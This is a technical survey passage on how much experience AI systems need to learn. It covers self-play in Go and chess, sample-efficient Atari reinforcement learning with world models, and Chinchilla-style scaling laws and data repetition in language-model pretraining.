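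Varying the search length resolves a conflict between AlphaZero's two training targets. Learning to predict results requires many games, which favours short searches, but a short search seldom gives a different move from the network's own choice, so the network learns little about moves from it. KataGo plays most moves quickly to finish more games, and trains only on positions where it searched deeply.

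KataGo learns more from each game than the single bit of who won, because it also predicts who will own each of the board's 361 points at the end. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the final ownership of each point shows that the prediction was wrong in that corner and right elsewhere. Wu suggests that the same approach should help whenever an outcome is made up of smaller events that a network can predict separately.

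The six factors multiply to about 9.1. The four that could apply to other games contribute 3.6, and the two that depend on Go contribute 2.6. This leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu attributes some of it to infrastructure and implementation, and suspects that the short tests understate the effect of the changes, several of which were becoming more useful as training continued. Searches that took less computation probably account for some of the rest. ELF used 1,600 simulations for every move, whereas KataGo's settings average 225 at first and 400 later. KataGo also began with a small network that took about a twenty-fourth as much computation to run as its final one.

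Most of the saving appears to be in compute rather than games. KataGo played 4.2 million games, a fifth of AlphaZero's total for Go but only slightly fewer than AlphaGo Zero played in three days. The comparison is rough because the programs reached different strengths and KataGo played some of its games on smaller boards. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) presents Go-Exploit, which makes training more sample-efficient by changing the positions from which self-play begins, and finds that two of KataGo's changes improve its efficiency further.

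### AlphaZero's games and a professional's

A chess professional who played five games a day, 300 days a year, for 60 years would play 90,000 games, most of them casual. AlphaZero played 44 million games in training, equal to about 490 such careers. It overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, or roughly 19 million games, equal to 210 careers. If the professional played ten games a day instead, both career counts would be halved.

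This ratio doesn't compare sample efficiencies, because AlphaZero and the professional reached different levels of play. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so AlphaZero must have passed the professional's level with fewer games. The professional also learns from coaches, books and other people's games, none of which are counted in her 90,000. But AlphaZero clearly could not have learned chess at the pace at which people play it, because at an hour a game its training would have lasted 5,000 years.

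### Whether data became unnecessary

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero gave some support to the idea that AI could do without data, because they learned Go, chess and shogi without human records. Such records may even have held earlier programs back. Tesauro's TD-Gammon had already shown that backgammon experts could be wrong. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls in a way that it rated as inferior, and tournament players almost entirely switched to the alternative after the program became known. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory over an earlier version shows that human games were not necessary, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that they were a hindrance, because the two versions also differed in their networks and search.

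In StarCraft, however, human games mattered a great deal. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 of them, which alone placed it above 84% of ranked players, and its later training penalized it for straying too far from human play. Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of human data in a smaller version of their experiment. The program's rating was 1,540 with full use of the data and 149 without any, while the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent was rated 418. They explain that random exploration is very unlikely to find a new strategy, such as building aircraft, because the strategy may require thousands of correct steps before it pays off, and a clumsy attempt makes the program lose more often.

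OpenAI Five trained without human games, but its designers supplied knowledge in other ways. They rewarded it for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, wrote fixed rules for buying items, and limited play to 17 of the game's 117 characters. Berner and colleagues say these rewards were important for successful training.

These programs all replaced human experience with a much larger amount of their own, which was possible because a simulator produced it quickly and without error. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, searches without being given the rules, but it still has to play a great many games. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work for any continuous contest between two opposing teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of it can be simulated in parallel.

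Tesauro saw the importance of that condition in 1995, noting that a simulated game offers potentially unlimited experience, while a program learning to trade in financial markets may have only a fixed amount of historical data. He recommended starting with problems that a computer can simulate almost completely. At one minute per attempt, a robot would have to work continuously for 84 years to match the number of chess games AlphaZero played in nine hours.

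## Learning a task from fewer real attempts

A robot can't practise for 84 years, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each real attempt. Atari games are a good measure of their progress because the games have stayed the same. The amount of play a program needs to reach a good average score has fallen about 500-fold.

### DQN and its 39 days of play

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen images and the score. It played 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play.

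For each screen, DQN's neural network gives every available action a number called its Q-value. This is a prediction of the total reward that will follow if the program takes that action and plays as well as it can afterwards. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, and sometimes a random one to find out what happens. Training then moves the Q-value of the chosen action towards a target:

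$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here *r* is the reward the action earned, *s′* is the next screen, and the max term is the highest Q-value of any action *a′* on that screen. The discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network gives firing a Q-value of 2.0. The shot scores 1 point, the best action on the next screen has a Q-value of 1.5, and *γ* is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so training raises firing's Q-value a little toward it.

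Points in one game mean something different from points in another, so researchers convert them:

$$\text{human-normalized score} = \frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Random play scores 0% and the human reference scores 100%. The reference is a professional games tester who had about two hours of practice on each game, according to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023). Researchers still use the tester's scores from the original DQN work, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists those scores for each game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that DQN has a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on a set of 26 games.

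### Why trial and error takes so many attempts

A program that starts with no knowledge has to reach a reward by chance before it can learn from it. Some Atari games allow 18 different actions, so random play produces a particular sequence of five about once in 1.9 million tries. The lack of early rewards can prevent learning even in a simple game like Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side. *Simulus* (2025) reports that two strong recent programs, DreamerV3 and STORM, averaged 0 points in Freeway after 100,000 steps, compared with a human reference score of 29.6.

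Once the program has found a reward, it must work out which earlier action led to it. Each update with the target formula passes information back only one step. If the decisive action came 20 steps before the reward, information about the reward needs at least 20 updates to reach it, and each update relies on another uncertain estimate. Taking the highest Q-value also favours overestimates. If 18 actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.8.

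Theorists can say how many samples are enough for small problems, in which it is possible to list every situation. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, the standard bound is

$$N \approx \frac{S \times A}{(1-\gamma)^3 \, \varepsilon^2}$$

*N* is the number of samples, each a single try of one action in one state. *S* is the number of states, *A* is the number of actions in each state, and *ε* is how far below the best possible total reward the user will accept. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and 1/(1 − *γ*) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter.

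Take a maze of 100 rooms with four exits each, and set *γ* to 0.9, so that about 10 steps matter and the total reward is at most 10. Accepting a shortfall of 0.5, or 5% of the maximum, gives

$$N \approx \frac{100 \times 4}{0.1^3 \times 0.5^2} = 1.6 \text{ million}$$

which is 4,000 tries of every exit in every room. With *γ* at 0.99, about 100 steps matter, and the same 5% takes 16 million samples. Halving the shortfall quadruples the number. In the worst case, no method can do much better than this.

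The bound assumes that the learner can try any exit in any room at any time. A learner that has to walk to each room may need far more samples. For Atari, the formula gives an impractically large number, because the console's 128 bytes of memory allow up to 10³⁰⁸ states. But the bound covers problems whose states have nothing in common. DQN could learn anyway because its neural network gives similar screens similar values, so it learns about many states from one sample.

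### More learning from the same play

DQN already reused its experience by storing past steps in a replay buffer and training on random batches of 32. It made one update for every four steps of play, so it used each step about eight times on average. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) define the replay ratio as the number of updates per step, which is 0.25 for DQN.

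OpenAI Five learned more slowly when it used each sample more than once, but DQN's method handles old data much better. DQN trains its network to predict a target calculated from what happened after an action and the current network's estimate of how good the next screen is, so the action can be useful for training even if the current network wouldn't have chosen it.

Kaiser and colleagues set a much lower limit on practice when they introduced SimPLe in 2019. Their test, now called Atari 100k, allows a program 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. That is just under two hours of play per game, about as much practice as the human tester had. The test leaves out games that require advanced exploration or long memory, so it makes programs look somewhat more capable than they are.

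Part of the early gain on this test came from retuning an old method. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, roughly matched SimPLe once researchers made it update its network more often. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned their version of Rainbow for a budget of a million steps, ten times what the test allows. Data-Efficient Rainbow, a version adapted to small amounts of data, has a median of 19%, compared with 14% for SimPLe, although SimPLe has the higher mean. Schwarzer and colleagues write that such retuning beat existing methods "without any algorithmic innovation". An enhanced Rainbow in *NASDAQ* (2026) reaches a median of 29%, about twice SimPLe's.

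Schwarzer and colleagues took reuse much further with a program called BBF. It makes eight updates per step, each on a batch of 32, so it uses each step about 256 times. Its network has about 39 million parameters in 15 layers, each four times the standard width.

Both changes need precautions to work well. A network that is trained too much on its first experiences fits them too closely and then learns poorly from later ones. BBF therefore partly erases its network after every 40,000 updates, or about 20 times in a full run. It resets the final layers to random values and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values. This requires no new samples, because all the recorded play is still in the buffer and the network can learn from it again.

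After each reset, BBF calculates its targets from the rewards of the next 10 steps instead of one, then reduces this to 3. Using more steps spreads information about a reward to earlier steps faster but leaves larger errors in the long run. BBF also raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997, which extends how far ahead rewards carry significant weight from about 2 seconds of play to about 22. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the larger network as BBF's most important component, followed by the extra updates and then the resets.

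BBF's average score over the middle half of its runs reaches human level with at most a sixteenth of the samples that DQN or Rainbow needs. A run takes about six hours on one graphics processor, three times as long as the gameplay it learns from. BBF makes 800,000 updates per game, compared with DQN's 12.5 million, but each update trains a much bigger network.

Further savings of this kind now take much more computation. Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five BBF networks side by side and averaged their Q-values, which shrinks the errors that the max term picks out. In the example of 18 worthless actions, averaging five independent estimates would reduce the overestimate from 1.8 to 0.8. At two updates per step, the five networks raised the average for the middle half of runs from 84% to 96%, using about eight times the computation. A single network about as large as the five combined reached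 72%, worse than the original, and used 14 times the computation.

A program can also reuse a step too often. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, tested one to eight updates per step on four games. Results on Alien and Amidar were better with four updates than with fewer, but eight could make results worse. Results on Bank Heist kept improving with more updates, while results on Breakout were best with little reuse.

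One cause they identify is a feedback loop. When firing earns a point, the network also raises the value of firing on the next, very similar screen. That raises the next target for firing, and the cycle repeats. In the extreme case, a single reward of 1 could inflate the Q-value to 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 100 when *γ* is 0.99. Chen and colleagues' remedy clearly helped in Alien but made little difference in the other three games, and sometimes did slight harm.

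### Practice inside a learned model

Unlike replay, a world model can predict what would have happened after a different action. SimPLe's model predicted every pixel of the next screen. Most pixels are background, and a mistake about the ball in Pong affects only a few of them. Kaiser and colleagues therefore stopped training on any pixel that the model already predicted with more than 97% confidence, which left the small moving objects. They also mixed the model's own predictions into its training inputs, because during simulated play it would have to predict new screens from ones it had already predicted.

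The Dreamer programs, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, practice by predicting short lists of numbers instead of pixels. One network compresses each screen into such a list, called the latent state, and another predicts how an action will change that state and what reward it will bring. Practice starts from a recorded moment and continues for 15 imagined steps. A network called the actor chooses the actions, and another, called the critic, estimates the reward still to come after the last step. Training then makes the actor more likely to choose actions that led to high predicted reward.

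A 15-step run covers only one second of an Atari game, but the critic makes such short runs useful. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that even 15 steps may be too many, because the model's errors accumulate. DreamerV3, released in 2023, has a mean score of 125% on Atari 100k but a median of only 49%. Its main advantage is that the same settings work on more than 150 tasks, so users don't have to use samples to tune it for each new task.

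### Search inside the model

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, looks ahead before each move using the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but with a learned world model in place of the rules. The model only has to predict the reward, the value of a position and the move probabilities that the search recommends, so it doesn't need to reproduce the screen.

MuZero works well with a great deal of data but badly with little. When Ye and colleagues ran it on Atari 100k, its human-normalized score had a mean of 56% and a median of 23%. They concluded that the model learns too little about how a game works from a few numbers per step, and made three changes to MuZero to produce EfficientZero.

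The most important change gives the model more to learn from. After each real step, EfficientZero compares the latent state the model predicted with the one it calculates from the actual next screen, and trains the model to bring them closer. A latent state contains at least a few hundred numbers, while a reward is a single number. To see the effect, Ye and colleagues trained a separate network to turn latent states back into pictures. That network could draw recognizable screens from the model's predictions only if the model had trained with this comparison.

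EfficientZero also predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps. In Pong, it is easy to see that a paddle that stays still will miss the ball, but hard to tell on which frame the point will be lost. The sum is the same whichever of those steps the point is lost on, so the model no longer has to predict the exact moment.

The remaining change deals with the age of stored play. Rewards that an early, clumsy version of the program earned say little about how well the current version would do from the same position. EfficientZero therefore calculates the value of a stored position as

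$$\text{value} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^l V$$

where the *r* terms are the recorded rewards of the next *l* steps and *V* is the value that a fresh search, with the current network, gives the position *l* steps later. For recent play, *l* is 5. It falls by one for every 30,000 training steps of age, to a minimum of 1, so the program relies less on old results and more on its current judgement. It also searches old positions again to find better moves, a technique from MuZero called reanalysis.

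Removing each change in turn gave these results.

| Version of EfficientZero | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 194% | 109% |
| Without comparing predicted and actual states | 88% | 34% |
| Without predicting summed rewards | 148% | 55% |
| Without the correction for old play | 147% | 84% |

EfficientZero was the first program to beat the human reference on both the mean (194.3%) and the median (109.0%) with two hours of play. Its results are close to those of DQN, which used 500 times as much data. Training EfficientZero on each game takes 7 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 12 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips for the original MuZero.

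EfficientZero V2 extends the method to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a robot's joint. The search can't try every possible angle, so it samples a few candidates and concentrates on those that look best. Some candidates come from the program's current policy for choosing actions, and some from a more spread-out version of it. To estimate the value of old positions, the program averages the results of many imagined continuations under its current policy. Wang and colleagues report that, with 50,000 to 200,000 steps per task, EfficientZero V2 did better than DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks, many of them simulated robot control. On Atari 100k, its mean score is 243% and its median is 129%.

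### Scores since 2024

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still names EfficientZero V2 as the best method on Atari 100k. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a median of 105%, the highest in their comparison, but they left out both versions of EfficientZero. The table combines their figures with those from Ye and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and *NASDAQ*.

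| Program | Year | Play per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 39 days | 220% | 96% |
| SimPLe | 2019 | 2 hours | 44% | 14% |
| Data-Efficient Rainbow | 2019 | 2 hours | 35% | 19% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 2 hours | 125% | 49% |
| BBF | 2023 | 2 hours | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2 hours | 243% | 129% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 2026 | 2 hours | 180% | 105% |

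Small differences here mean little, because the teams ran their programs different numbers of times and sometimes got different results from the same program. Chen and colleagues, for example, list DreamerV3 at 112%. Still, the large jump came in 2021, and the average score has improved slowly since 2024. Data requirements fell much faster than that over the whole period, and a later section gives the rate.

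The mean also depends heavily on a few games. EfficientZero scored 414 points in Breakout, where the human reference is 30.5, which gives a normalized score of 1,432%. Without Breakout, its mean would be 145% instead of 194%. The median can exceed 100% even when a program fails badly at many games. EfficientZero beat the human reference in 14 of the 26 games but scored below 10% in six.

### Games that programs still fail

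EfficientZero failed most clearly in Private Eye, where it scored 97 points, compared with 25 for random play and 69,571 for the human reference. It scored about 2% of the human level in Seaquest and 5% in Frostbite and Chopper Command. It reached 8% in Alien and Amidar, and later programs have hardly improved on its results in those two games.

| Game | Human | EfficientZero (2021) | DreamerV3 (2023) | *Simulus* (2025) | *NASDAQ* (2026) |
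|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 809 | 1,118 | 687 | 1,183 |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 149 | 97 | 102 | 158 |

Using stored data better does little to help a program that seldom finds rewards. People have the advantage of knowing what keys and ladders are for before they start to play. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern outside Atari. Their method made large gains in games with frequent rewards but did little for mazes, where success depends on exploration and long plans.

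Researchers still let programs train on as many frames as DQN used for the hardest Atari games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) gives its program 200 million frames on each game in a "challenging set". The 500-fold saving therefore applies to average scores on 26 selected games, not to Atari as a whole.

### Whether larger world models help

In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) tested whether Atari world models improve as they grow, as language models generally do. He trained models with 2 to 96 layers (about 6 million to 300 million parameters) on 100,000 recorded steps from each game and measured how well they predicted unseen play.

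The effect of model size depended on the game. Larger models were better in 12 games and worse in six, including Alien, Amidar and Breakout. In six others, including Freeway, even a small model was enough. In Pong and Q\*bert, adding layers helped at some sizes and hurt at others. In Pong, predictions improved up to 8 layers, got worse between 12 and 48, and were best at 96. Where larger models did worse, the cause was overfitting. In Amidar, a 4-layer model could already reproduce its training data almost perfectly, and models with 8 to 12 layers predicted new play best.

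Kim then trained each model on all 26 games together, the largest with about 1.2 billion parameters. Once these models were big enough to fit their training data, making them bigger did not hurt performance in any game. Kim suggests the variety of games prevents overfitting much as a larger dataset would. The joint models also trained on 26 times as much data in total, although preliminary tests suggest the benefit persists with a fixed training budget. At equal size, a model trained on one game still predicted that game better than a joint model.

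To check whether good predictions lead to good play, Kim trained players entirely inside the best single-game models. In the real games, the players reached a median of 77% of the level of the expert program that had recorded the data. This result isn't comparable with the Atari 100k results, because the expert had practised for hundreds of millions of steps. Random actions made up only 40% of the recording after the first 1,000 steps and 20% after 10,000, so the models were trained on skilled play that a beginner would not have reached in two hours.

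Joint training has not yet reduced the play needed per game. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on all 26 games, with 100,000 steps per game. Its mean score was 110%, slightly below the 114% of 26 separate STORM-type models, but it used half as many parameters.

### Minecraft from recordings alone

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes thousands of actions, because the player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground. DreamerV3 was the first program to find one without human demonstrations, and it learned by playing the game. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap released in 2025, found diamonds without playing the game during training.

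The model learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, which included the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict how the video would continue after each action, then to imitate the players, and finally to improve on their play through reinforcement learning within its own predictions. The rewards came from labels in the recordings that marked when players had obtained an item. Kim notes that the model can predict in steps of different sizes, which makes it fast enough to generate detailed scenes in real time.

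In the real game, Dreamer 4 found diamonds in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. Even so, it did substantially better than earlier programs that had learned by imitation from about 100 times as much data. The model also learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video included a record of the actions. This could matter for robots, because there is plenty of video of people doing things but little data on their exact movements.

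Dreamer 4 learned without any real attempts of its own, but it needed recordings of 2,500 hours of play, which is more than three months without a break. The recordings included successful play, so Dreamer 4 didn't have to discover for itself that diamonds exist, as a program starting from nothing would.

### Whether imagined experience counts

If imagined steps count as experience, SimPLe's advantage over DQN, which had 39 days of play, is smaller, and EfficientZero's disappears. SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined steps would take about 12 days at normal playing speed. EfficientZero makes 120,000 updates with 256 stored positions each, and searches nearly all of those positions again, using 50 imagined steps for each. That comes to at least 1.5 billion imagined steps, or more than three years of play.

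Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argues that the total amount of practice matters, whether real or imagined. If AlphaZero could have learned the rules of chess from only 100 games with an outside simulator and played the rest of its roughly 40 million games internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He adds that a person replaying a game in her head pays little attention to her surroundings, so imagined practice replaces other experience. In his view, the ability to practice in imagination is useful where data is scarce but mostly irrelevant when comparing AI systems with people.

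The argument for counting only real attempts is that real interaction is the only scarce kind. Kim describes trial and error inside a world model as having no real-world cost, and someone with one robot and many processors would agree. A model's imagined steps can also run in parallel and faster than real time, unlike a person's. Someone who pays for real attempts would spend 500 times less on them with EfficientZero than with DQN, however many steps EfficientZero imagines.

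As with self-play games, the right count depends on the purpose. Byrnes's total is better for judging whether AI systems learn as efficiently as people, as long as the comparison also counts what people rehearse in their heads.

Imagined steps also differ from real ones because they can teach a program only what follows from its existing model. The rules of chess determine the result of every move, so imagined games are as good as real ones if the model captures those rules perfectly. In Private Eye, a program that has never come across a reward can't learn to find one through imagined play, and practice in a faulty model teaches it to exploit the faults. In Kim's experiment, players tended to do worse in games where the rewards were harder to predict.

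Sometimes a program can get a model of its task without learning it from samples. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the source code of several simulated tasks, including small StarCraft battles and grid puzzles. The agent read the rules, wrote a program to play, and revised it after test runs. These programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far fewer trials, and in some tasks the agent needed no trials. The method requires source code, which a real towel or particle accelerator doesn't have. The trial count also excludes the text that had already taught the language model to read and write code.

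## How much text a language model needs

A coding agent's language model first learns from text, in a stage called pretraining. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 50% means a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% means a loss of 2.30. Training lowers the average loss. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. An average loss of 2 is a perplexity of 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

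Language models train on huge amounts of text, even though every token produces a correction to the model. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens in 2020, and open models released since 2024 have processed 15 to 40 trillion.

### The scaling law

The loss depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

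$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for a limited amount of training text.

The published constants in the Chinchilla scaling formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the results of about 240 of the original training runs from the colours of the dots in one of the published graphs, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had made the errors worse.

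| | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.97. More text reduces only the last term, and halving that term takes 6.7 times as many tokens.

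With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, since training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*. The best split is the one at which 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss equally, which means

$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Because *α* and *β* are similar, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on about 3.2 times as many tokens. OpenAI researchers had earlier recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens, partly because they judged short training runs by results from partway through longer ones, which made the short runs look worse than they were.

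Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above. It used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, only 0.03 higher than Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

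Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. The original constants in its fitted scaling law imply about 70 at that scale, but the corrected constants are consistent with 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the published parameter counts differ by up to 15% from those implied by the models' designs. The best ratio stayed at about 20 whichever counts they used.

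### Why developers use far more text than the rule suggests

Few developers now follow the rule. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that the open model OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times the recommended amount of text, and Llama 3 70B on more than 10 times.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
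| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| OLMo-7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 351 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,125 |

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion.

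The rule minimizes the compute used for training but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "overtraining", or training on more text than the rule suggests, as a deliberate way to produce a small model that is cheap to run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, 100 times what the rule suggests. According to the corrected formula, a model with 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss with 640 billion tokens and about a sixth of the training compute, but running it would take 4.3 times as much compute per token. After about 12 trillion tokens of use, the small model would have used less compute in total. With 100 million users who each use 1,000 tokens a day, reaching that point would take about four months.

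The token counts of recent models are therefore weak evidence of how much text a model needs to reach a given loss. Developers chose to use more text, which has been plentiful, to make the models cheaper to run.

### How much data a larger model could save

The formula also shows how far model size can replace text. At the compute-optimal point, the size penalty is *β*/*α* times the data penalty, so together they are (1 + *β*/*α*) times the data penalty. An infinitely large model has no size penalty. Its data penalty could therefore grow to that total without raising the loss, and the number of tokens could fall by a factor of

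$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. The corrected constants show that finite models get part of the saving.

| Model size, relative to the optimum | Reduction in tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 100 times | 5.3 times | 19 times |
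| Infinite | 7.1 times | Infinite |

Doubling a model from its optimal size is worthwhile where text is scarce, since it saves more than 40% of the tokens for about 15% more training compute. Going from 10 to 100 times the optimal size saves much less and takes more than six times as much compute.

An overtrained model starts from a different place. If it has already used *m* times the optimal number of tokens, the saving becomes

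$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\, m^{\beta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For *m* = 100, this gives a factor of 144 with the original constants, 140 with those constants rounded as published, and 179 with the corrected ones. Most of this saving comes from undoing the overtraining. Enlarging the example model from 8 billion to 34 billion parameters cuts the text from 16 trillion tokens to 640 billion, a factor of 25. The remaining factor of 7, down to about 90 billion tokens, comes from making the model infinitely large.

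These calculations assume that the formula holds for models that are huge relative to their data, where the evidence for it is weakest. A model ten times the optimal size would have about 0.6 tokens per parameter, and one 100 times the optimal size would have 0.04. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their fit because the formula described them badly. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and some had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute.

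The formula also treats the two penalties as independent, so extra text lowers the loss equally in small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) that this is false when text is scarce and models train on it repeatedly. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, and the larger models gained more from extra text. A formula that links the two penalties predicted the results for 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, against 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. *Skaling* (2026) also finds that linking model size and data mostly improves predictions, including for models larger than those used in the fit. The factor of 7 is therefore a rough guide that nobody has demonstrated.

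### Reading the same text again

The supply of text matters more each year because compute grows much faster. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text, while pretraining compute quadruples each year. (A later section covers forecasts of when text will run out.) The obvious response is to train on the same text more than once, as developers have long done with their best sources. Chinchilla's training, for example, went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times.

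The first large study of repetition was by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that made one pass over 178 billion. They estimated the value of repeated text as

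$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, *R*\* is about 15, and *D′* is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. Four passes are as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are as useful as one pass over 10.5 times as much. More passes can't raise this above 16 times.

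A later paper, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), suggests that no single value of *R*\* fits every model. Its authors trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, then added up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased ones. In their fit, *R*\* falls as model size and fresh text per parameter increase. At 20 tokens per parameter, their constants imply that endless repetition adds at most the equivalent of about 14 times the original text in fresh text for a model with 30 million parameters, and 4 times for one with 600 million. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters gives 1.5 times. They conclude that the advice to make four passes suits only models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should make fewer.

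That extrapolation may be too pessimistic. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained, the newer formula would predict a loss about 2% higher after four passes, but they measured an increase of only 0.5%. The two teams used different text and settings, so the comparison isn't exact, but four passes seem fairly safe at that size. Much less is known about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

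### Learning more from each pass

Repeating text eventually does harm because the model starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues studied how to prevent this with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes for each. So under ordinary training, the saving in text that the Chinchilla formula predicts for larger models can disappear.

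Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, so a parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up. The best setting for large models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

They then trained several models separately, each with a different random start and order of text, and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that a text contains many useful patterns and each model happens to learn different ones.

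| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data saving at the estimated limit | Data saving with models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 (estimated limit) | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
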